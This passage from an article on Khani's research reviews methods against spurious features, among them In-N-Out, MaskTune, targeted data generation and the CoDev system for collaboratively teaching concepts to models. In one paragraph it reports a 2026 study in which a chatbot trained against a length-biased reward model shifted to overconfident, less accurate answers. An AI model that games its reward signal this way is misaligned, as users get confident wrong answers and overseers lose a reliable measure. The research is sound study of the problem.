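3. Train the second model on the real task, using the true labels and the labels from step 1.

The final model doesn't need the auxiliary information to make predictions. The paper reports these accuracies for identifying cropland, where the new region is Indiana and Kentucky, and for classifying land cover, where it is Africa:

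| Use of auxiliary information | Cropland, familiar states | Cropland, new states | Land cover, outside Africa | Land cover, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 90.3% | 75.9% | 58.3% |
| As input | 95.3% | 84.2% | 76.6% | 54.8% |
| As pre-training target | 95.1% | 91.6% | 72.5% | 61.0% |
| In-N-Out | 95.5% | 91.9% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

Using the information as an input helped a little in familiar places and hurt in new ones. For cropland, location coordinates caused much of the harm. With vegetation data alone as input, accuracy in the new states was 1.5 points above the baseline. In-N-Out's lead over pre-training alone in the new regions is within the margin of error over five trials, and its clearest gain is five points, for land cover outside Africa. On a CelebA task, in which people wearing hats represented the new region, extra attributes such as makeup and beards helped both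 as inputs and as targets.

### MaskTune: hiding what the model relied on

The methods so far require someone to name the suspect feature in advance. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) removes that requirement for images. The method trains a model in the usual way, then computes a heat map for each training image, showing which pixels contributed most to the prediction. It blacks out pixels whose scores are more than two standard deviations above the image's mean and trains the model for one more pass over the masked images at a low learning rate. Hiding these pixels forces the model to use other features. Longer retraining made the model lose useful features it had already learned.

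When models are trained to predict hair color on CelebA, the hardest group is blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training photos. Ordinary training classified 47.2% of them correctly and MaskTune 78.0%, while the best earlier method without any group labels reached 55.0%. Average accuracy was lower with MaskTune, at 91.3% compared with 95.6% for ordinary training. Methods that used group labels to choose among models reached up to 83.2% on the hardest group.

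Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The researchers found mislabeled species and stray extra birds in it. Correcting these errors raised the worst group's accuracy under ordinary training from 60% to 80.8%. The new method, MaskTune, then raised it to 86.4%, a smaller gain than the one from correcting the data.

MaskTune can also abstain. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, nobody can tell from the data whether the label "cow" refers to the animal or the grass. The original model may rely on the grass and the retrained one on the animal. As under the unanimity rule, the system answers only if both models agree. For the linear case, the paper proves that they agree on a new example only if the hidden feature still relates to the other features as it did in training.

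Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities, and the system abstains when the product is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the error rate fell from 9.0% when the system answered everything to 4.7% when it abstained on about a tenth of the images. The best earlier method had the same error rate when it abstained equally often. Unlike the 2016 system, this one has no guarantee, because both models can give the same wrong answer.

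The method hides whatever feature the model used first, even a core one, and the features the model uses next may be spurious too. The method may also fail when the misleading signal, such as a faint tint from a particular medical scanner, covers the whole image, because there is no single spot to black out.

### Spurious features in current models

Later theory supports the view that reliance on spurious features is a by-product of ordinary training. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, asked how far a model's output still follows the label "boat" when a truck replaces the boat and the blue background stays. They studied linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and proved that the penalty giving the lowest error on familiar data also leaves some reliance on the background. Overparameterization acts like such a penalty. A developer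 who tunes only for accuracy on familiar data will therefore tend to keep some of the reliance. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) contains a related proof for a nonlinear network, in which a simple spurious feature competes with the harder true signal during training and eventually suppresses it. Penalties meant to discourage shortcuts are not a sure cure, since they can suppress the core features as well, as Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*

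Larger models do not reliably solve the problem either. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text. Bigger models were better at general image recognition (a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy). But on a test where both the background and a nearby object suggest the wrong type of car, size made almost no difference to accuracy in the worst group (a correlation of 0.05). The amount of training data mattered more (0.41). Its quality also mattered, as models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% in the worst group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered one of similar size. This fits Khani and Liang's advice to collect more varied data. However, the largest model tested had only 3.6 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

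Identity terms still affect moderation by language models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four recent models that classified hate speech with a balanced accuracy above 95% on a standard test. But swapping only the group named in a hateful sentence changed the verdict for 0.9% of sentence templates with the best model, MiniMax, and 10.5% with the worst, Hy4. False alarms also persist, at least in small older models. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. Masking words would probably not be enough to prevent this, because *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) links false alarms to whole topics, above all politics.

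The finding that removing one spurious feature can strengthen another has a close parallel in chatbot training. Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a second model that scores answers and tends to score long ones higher. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for length while training a small Llama model. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused no such drop. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

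## Work at Microsoft on people correcting language models together

Khani's two papers from 2023 are about users who notice that a language model gets something wrong and want to correct it. These users supply the labels, whereas most of the work described so far starts with correct labels and examines what a model learns from them. The users have to convey an idea with a few examples, and Khani had already studied at Stanford how people do this with each other.

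Khani, Goodman and Liang (2018), in *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games*, had pairs of strangers play a game online. Both players see the same six objects, but one sees only the letter on each object and the other sees only the digit. They take turns sending at most two words to find the object with a given combination, such as B2. Either player can end the game by clicking on an object. If the letter player says "square" and the partner replies "circle", the letter player can conclude that the square does not have a 2, since the partner would otherwise have clicked on it.

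The researchers' model gives each word one fixed meaning and derives the rest from planning ahead, inference from earlier messages, and pragmatics. Pragmatics here means reasoning about why the partner chose this message over another. The researchers collected 1,680 games, and the model predicted people's moves better than a rule that favors the most informative message. Its predictions became clearly worse without pragmatics and slightly worse without planning. Remembering the whole conversation helped only in longer games.

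### Predicting which weaknesses more data can fix

In 2022 Rajani and co-authors found that a sentiment classifier with 95% accuracy overall reached only 85% on reviews of movie theaters. Collecting more reviews at random adds few difficult ones, and adding many examples for one group can make the classifier worse on another. In *Targeted Data Generation* (2023), He, Ribeiro and Khani therefore tried to predict which low-accuracy groups would benefit from new examples before anyone wrote them.

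They started with labeled examples that the model had not trained on and sorted them into clusters of similar sentences. The errors were scattered across the clusters when they measured similarity with a general-purpose tool, but most fell into a few clusters when they used the model's own internal representation of each sentence.

For each cluster, they then do a trial run of the repair. They add part of the cluster to the training data, train a new model and compare it with the old one:

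generalization = new accuracy − old accuracy, on the held-out part of the cluster

interference = old accuracy − new accuracy, on the validation data as a whole

A cluster is worth repairing if generalization is high and interference is close to zero or negative. A variant in which every cluster contained only one label showed why both numbers are necessary. On SST, a dataset of sentences from movie reviews, generalization averaged 13 points but interference averaged 19, probably because the new model had simply learned to give the cluster's label more often. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, the single-label clusters had the better balance (4.1 points against 3.0), but He and colleagues rejected them there too because they suspected the same cause.

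The trial run also ruled out a set of question pairs from the website Quora, where every way of clustering gave high interference and a pilot with extra data brought no tangible benefit. The labels were inconsistent. Annotators had marked "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" as duplicates, but not "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?". More examples cannot fix inconsistent labels, so the researchers recommend cleaning the data instead.

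For the other two datasets, twelve people each worked on one weak cluster for 90 minutes. In one MNLI cluster, the model wrongly inferred statements about all from statements about one. For example, it took "Pray be seated, mademoiselle" to imply "Please, everyone be seated." GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote sentences similar to those in each cluster, and the person working on that cluster labeled them. A second, small model trained only on the cluster helped choose the sentences, because those on which it disagreed with the main model were most likely to reveal an error. Sentences that the main model got wrong were added to its training data.

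The table shows accuracy in percent. The comparison methods are reweighting, which trains the model to do better on its worst cluster, and automatic paraphrasing of the existing examples.

| Method | SST, weak clusters | SST, all | MNLI, weak clusters | MNLI, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.45 | 93.77 | 60.57 | 93.46 |
| Reweighting | 80.37 | 93.49 | 58.57 | 93.46 |
| Paraphrasing | 80.02 | 92.26 | 53.32 | 86.45 |
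| Targeted data, one cluster at a time | 83.60 | – | 65.03 | – |
| Targeted data, all clusters together | 83.00 | 94.32 | 64.85 | 93.62 |

Accuracy did improve in the weak clusters, but the MNLI clusters average only 88 examples. The overall gains amount to about eight of 4,908 examples on MNLI and two or three of some 436 on SST. The gains depended on choosing the clusters. When GPT-3 instead wrote variations on randomly chosen SST examples, accuracy in the weak clusters fell to 78.91%.

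He and colleagues write that every selected cluster improved, but by their own figures, accuracy on three of the ten MNLI clusters did not change when the model trained on everyone's sentences together. One of the three had risen from 55.56% to 66.67% with its own new data, then lost the entire gain when the other clusters' data was added. The trial run could not have predicted this loss because it measures interference with the original data, not between repairs.

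Researchers have since built many more tools for finding weaknesses. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) lists several that use the weaknesses they find to generate or select training data, and warns that even precisely locating a weakness may not settle which remedy to use. The 2023 trial run shows only whether one remedy, more data, is likely to work.

### Teaching a model a concept

Users often begin with a rule they want a model to follow, such as "religion does not connote sentiment". *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) calls such a rule a *concept* and presents CoDev, a method that lets several users teach concepts to one shared model. The final conference version is titled *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* and calls the method CoAlign, but the method and main results are the same.

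The obvious way to teach the rule about religion is to add many neutral sentences that contain religious words. The model may then learn a shortcut, that every sentence with a religious word is neutral, and classify "I love Islam" as neutral as well. That breaks another user's concept, that "love" followed by anything is positive. This kind of damage is *interference*. Users can hardly prevent it by planning, since few people can list all the cases in which their rule does and does not apply. CoDev helps them find those cases in a loop:

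1. The user writes a few labeled examples. In a pilot study, one user began with "Alice practices Islam" and "Marco goes to the mosque", both neutral, and "Lewis is a terrorist", negative.
2. CoDev trains a small *local model* on this user's examples alone. The *global model*, which all users share, learns from the original data and from everyone's concepts.
3. GPT-3 receives some of the user's examples and writes similar sentences. CoDev prefers to send it examples on which the local and global models disagree, so that the new sentences are likely to be contested too.
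4. The user gets a batch of the new sentences, again mostly contested ones, rejects any that fall outside the concept and labels the rest.
5. Both models train on the new labels. The loop ends when new sentences no longer produce disagreements.

The local model can learn from so few examples because it only has to be right within one narrow subject. Its frequent early mistakes do no harm, because when the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so every label corrects an error. The greater risk is that both models agree on a wrong answer, so CoDev also shows the user some sentences on which they agree, and does so less often as the local model becomes more reliable.

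Khani and Ribeiro analyze the loop with the same minimum-norm models as in the 2021 paper on spurious features. In their example, an input consists of three numbers, and the first two are equal in every input that belongs to the concept. The user supplies one example, (1, 1, 0), and the original data contain one, (0, 1, 1), both with the value 2. The local model is fitted only to the user's example and has the weights (1, 1, 0). The global model is fitted to both examples and has the weights (2/3, 4/3, 2/3).

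Both models fit the user's example, but for the new input (0, 0, 1) the local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts 2/3. They differ because the user's example contains no information about the third number, while the global model has learned a weight for that number from the original data. If the user labels the new input 0, the global weights become (0, 2, 0). The global model then fits all three examples and agrees with the local model on every input in the concept.

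The researchers also prove an upper limit on the number of such questions, assuming that whatever the user's examples leave open really makes no difference to the answer. Under that assumption, a disagreement can arise only in a direction that the user's examples leave open and that the original data overlap with but do not settle. There is one such direction here, and one label was enough.

### When a new concept breaks an old one

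Two concepts about duplicate questions on Quora show how a conflict arises. Under the older concept, being something is the same as not being its opposite, so "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?" are duplicates. Under the newer one, a modifier changes the question, so "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" are not duplicates. The language model tested, RoBERTa-Large, was 92.2% accurate on the whole dataset but only 14% accurate on examples of the older concept and 22% on examples of the newer one.

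The concepts are compatible, but their examples have opposite effects on a model. In the first set, two questions can differ by several words and still be the same, while in the second, a single extra word makes them different. A model that generalizes too far from the second set may start to classify true duplicates from the first as different questions, and may do the same with "Is he an artist?" and "Is he an artist among other people?"

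CoDev detects this by keeping the local model of every earlier concept. After someone teaches the concept about modifiers, CoDev compares the updated global model with the local model for opposites on newly generated questions. If their answers differ, CoDev reopens the loop for the older concept and prompts that concept's user to label the questions where they differ. The global model learns from these labels when each rule applies. CoDev protects the original data similarly, treating the original model as one more user and retraining on the original examples where the original and current models differ most.

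Khani and Ribeiro compared CoDev with AdaTest, an earlier tool by Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg that also uses GPT-3 to find errors. AdaTest's users had worked on six concepts until they had trouble finding more failures. Starting from their data, CoDev quickly found about five more kinds of error in each concept.

To measure interference, the researchers trained one model on the older concept's data and another on both concepts' data. They then generated new questions for the older concept and labeled 50 on which the two models disagreed. "Broken" means that adding the new concept turned a right answer into a wrong one, and "fixed" means the reverse. The second pair of concepts is two similar rules about synonyms and opposites.

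| Concepts | Method | Broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, then modifiers | CoDev | 7 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Opposites, then modifiers | AdaTest | 24 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Synonyms, then "less X" as "more of the opposite" | CoDev | 9 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Synonyms, then "less X" as "more of the opposite" | AdaTest | 18 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

CoDev did much less damage than AdaTest, although for the conflicting pair it still broke slightly more answers than it fixed. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. A question pair is either a duplicate or not, so every valid disagreement is a break or a fix. This means only 12 of CoDev's 50 cases in the first row were usable. The researchers set the others aside as invalid, off topic or unclear. The counts also cover only cases where the two models disagree, and don't show how often they disagree.

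### Biased examples, small margins and four users

A more convincing experiment tested what happens when a user's first examples are misleading. The concept was the sentiment of Amazon reviews that mention "battery life" or "my skin". In the ten starting examples, every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative. CoDev then added ten examples in each of five rounds, with a classifier of 98.6% accuracy replacing the human labeler. For comparison, the researchers added the same number of random reviews with the same bias as the starting examples.

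| Training | Accuracy on reviews with the bias | Accuracy on all battery and skin reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| More biased reviews | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| CoDev | 94.9% | 94.5% |

Additional biased reviews improved the model only where the misleading pattern held. With CoDev, GPT-3 began to write reviews that broke the pattern, because those were the reviews the local and starting models disagreed on.

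Khani and Ribeiro also tested the selection rule by itself, using a pool of existing sentences in place of GPT-3. They compared it with random selection and with uncertainty sampling, a simple standard method that picks the examples a model is least sure about. When a model had to learn two logical concepts at once, average accuracy was 89.6% with random selection, 91.6% with uncertainty sampling and 91.9% with CoDev. For four categories of Amazon products, the figures were 87.6%, 87.9% and 88.2%. These are averages over ten runs without a margin of error, and CoDev's 0.3-point lead over uncertainty sampling is too small to matter much in practice.

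Four people took part in the pilot study, three of whom had no background in AI. Each chose a concept and worked through five to seven rounds. One user found that the global model already classified all of their examples about Islam correctly. In the first round, however, it rated "Alice practices Islam daily" as negative, and the local model rated "Alice is a radical Islamist" as neutral. The user considered both ratings wrong. As the rounds went on, the contested sentences moved closer to the edge of the concept, until the users could no longer say what the right label was.

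All four users reported that the model had come to match their concept better. The study had no comparison group, and the users worked on separate concepts, so it shows that people need help working out what they mean but provides no evidence about collaboration. The MNLI experiment in the paper with He comes closest to testing collaboration, because it put ten people's sentences into one model. The clusters interfered with each other so much that the researchers had to give the original data twice the weight of the new sentences.

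### Building models like Wikipedia

On a personal website, Khani defines alignment as making sure that machine learning models "conform to human values and intentions". Khani hopes that people will one day develop language models the way they develop open-source software or Wikipedia, with many contributors making them better and fairer. Contributors would need help conveying what they know and a way to check what a proposed change does. Khani compares the missing tools to "diffs", which show programmers what differs between two versions of a file, and "regression tests", which check that new code has not broken anything that used to work. Khani calls CoDev "a small step in this direction".

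CoDev provides a kind of regression test, because it checks every later change against the local models of earlier concepts. It is less useful for showing what a change altered, as a diff would, because retraining can alter a model's behavior anywhere and users see the effects only on the sentences that GPT-3 happens to write.

The comparison with Wikipedia is weakest on who decides when people disagree. Wikipedia and open-source projects have procedures for disputes, and administrators or maintainers who can enforce a decision. Khani and Ribeiro assume that every sentence has one correct label, which rules out real disagreement. If two users insisted on opposite labels for the same sentence, the global model could match only one of them, and CoDev has no procedure for choosing between them. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that CoDev can at least reveal such disputes, and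 they suggest handling them through discussion, voting or a model that reflects several views. CoDev also has no safeguard against a user who deliberately teaches the model something harmful.

Even without open disputes, the method contains a decision about whose wishes count. Its stated goal is to minimize the average error across the original data and all concepts, weighting each equally. A rule that matters to one person therefore counts as much as one that matters to millions, and someone who submits ten concepts has ten times the influence of someone who submits one. How to do better was an open problem for other methods too. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* that it was unclear how to collect and use feedback without bias, especially on highly subjective values.

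It is also uncertain whether the method would work for a general-purpose assistant. The experiments cover only classification, where a model picks from a short list of labels, while an assistant writes open-ended text. Khani and Ribeiro suggest an approach they did not test, in which each user trains a small classifier to judge whether an answer respects the user's concept, and developers then train the assistant against all these classifiers instead of a single reward model.

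The number of checks could become a problem too. Each new concept has to be compared with every earlier one, which comes to 4,950 comparisons for 100 concepts. The comparisons take little compute because the local models are small, but a person has to label sentences for each conflict, possibly long after teaching the original concept. Such checks are still needed, as the side effects of Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty showed in 2026.

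### Since the move to OpenAI

Khani moved to OpenAI shortly before the CoDev paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in December 2023. In September 2025, Khani's own publication list had no entry later than 2023. In July 2026, Khani's page in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, also ended with the CoDev paper, though it includes only four of Khani's publications. The latest public appearances on Khani's website are also from 2023: a talk and panel at the trustML-Unlimited workshop, and a panel on applications of AI with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. These lists don't cover work inside the company, so they don't show what Khani has contributed to OpenAI's models.
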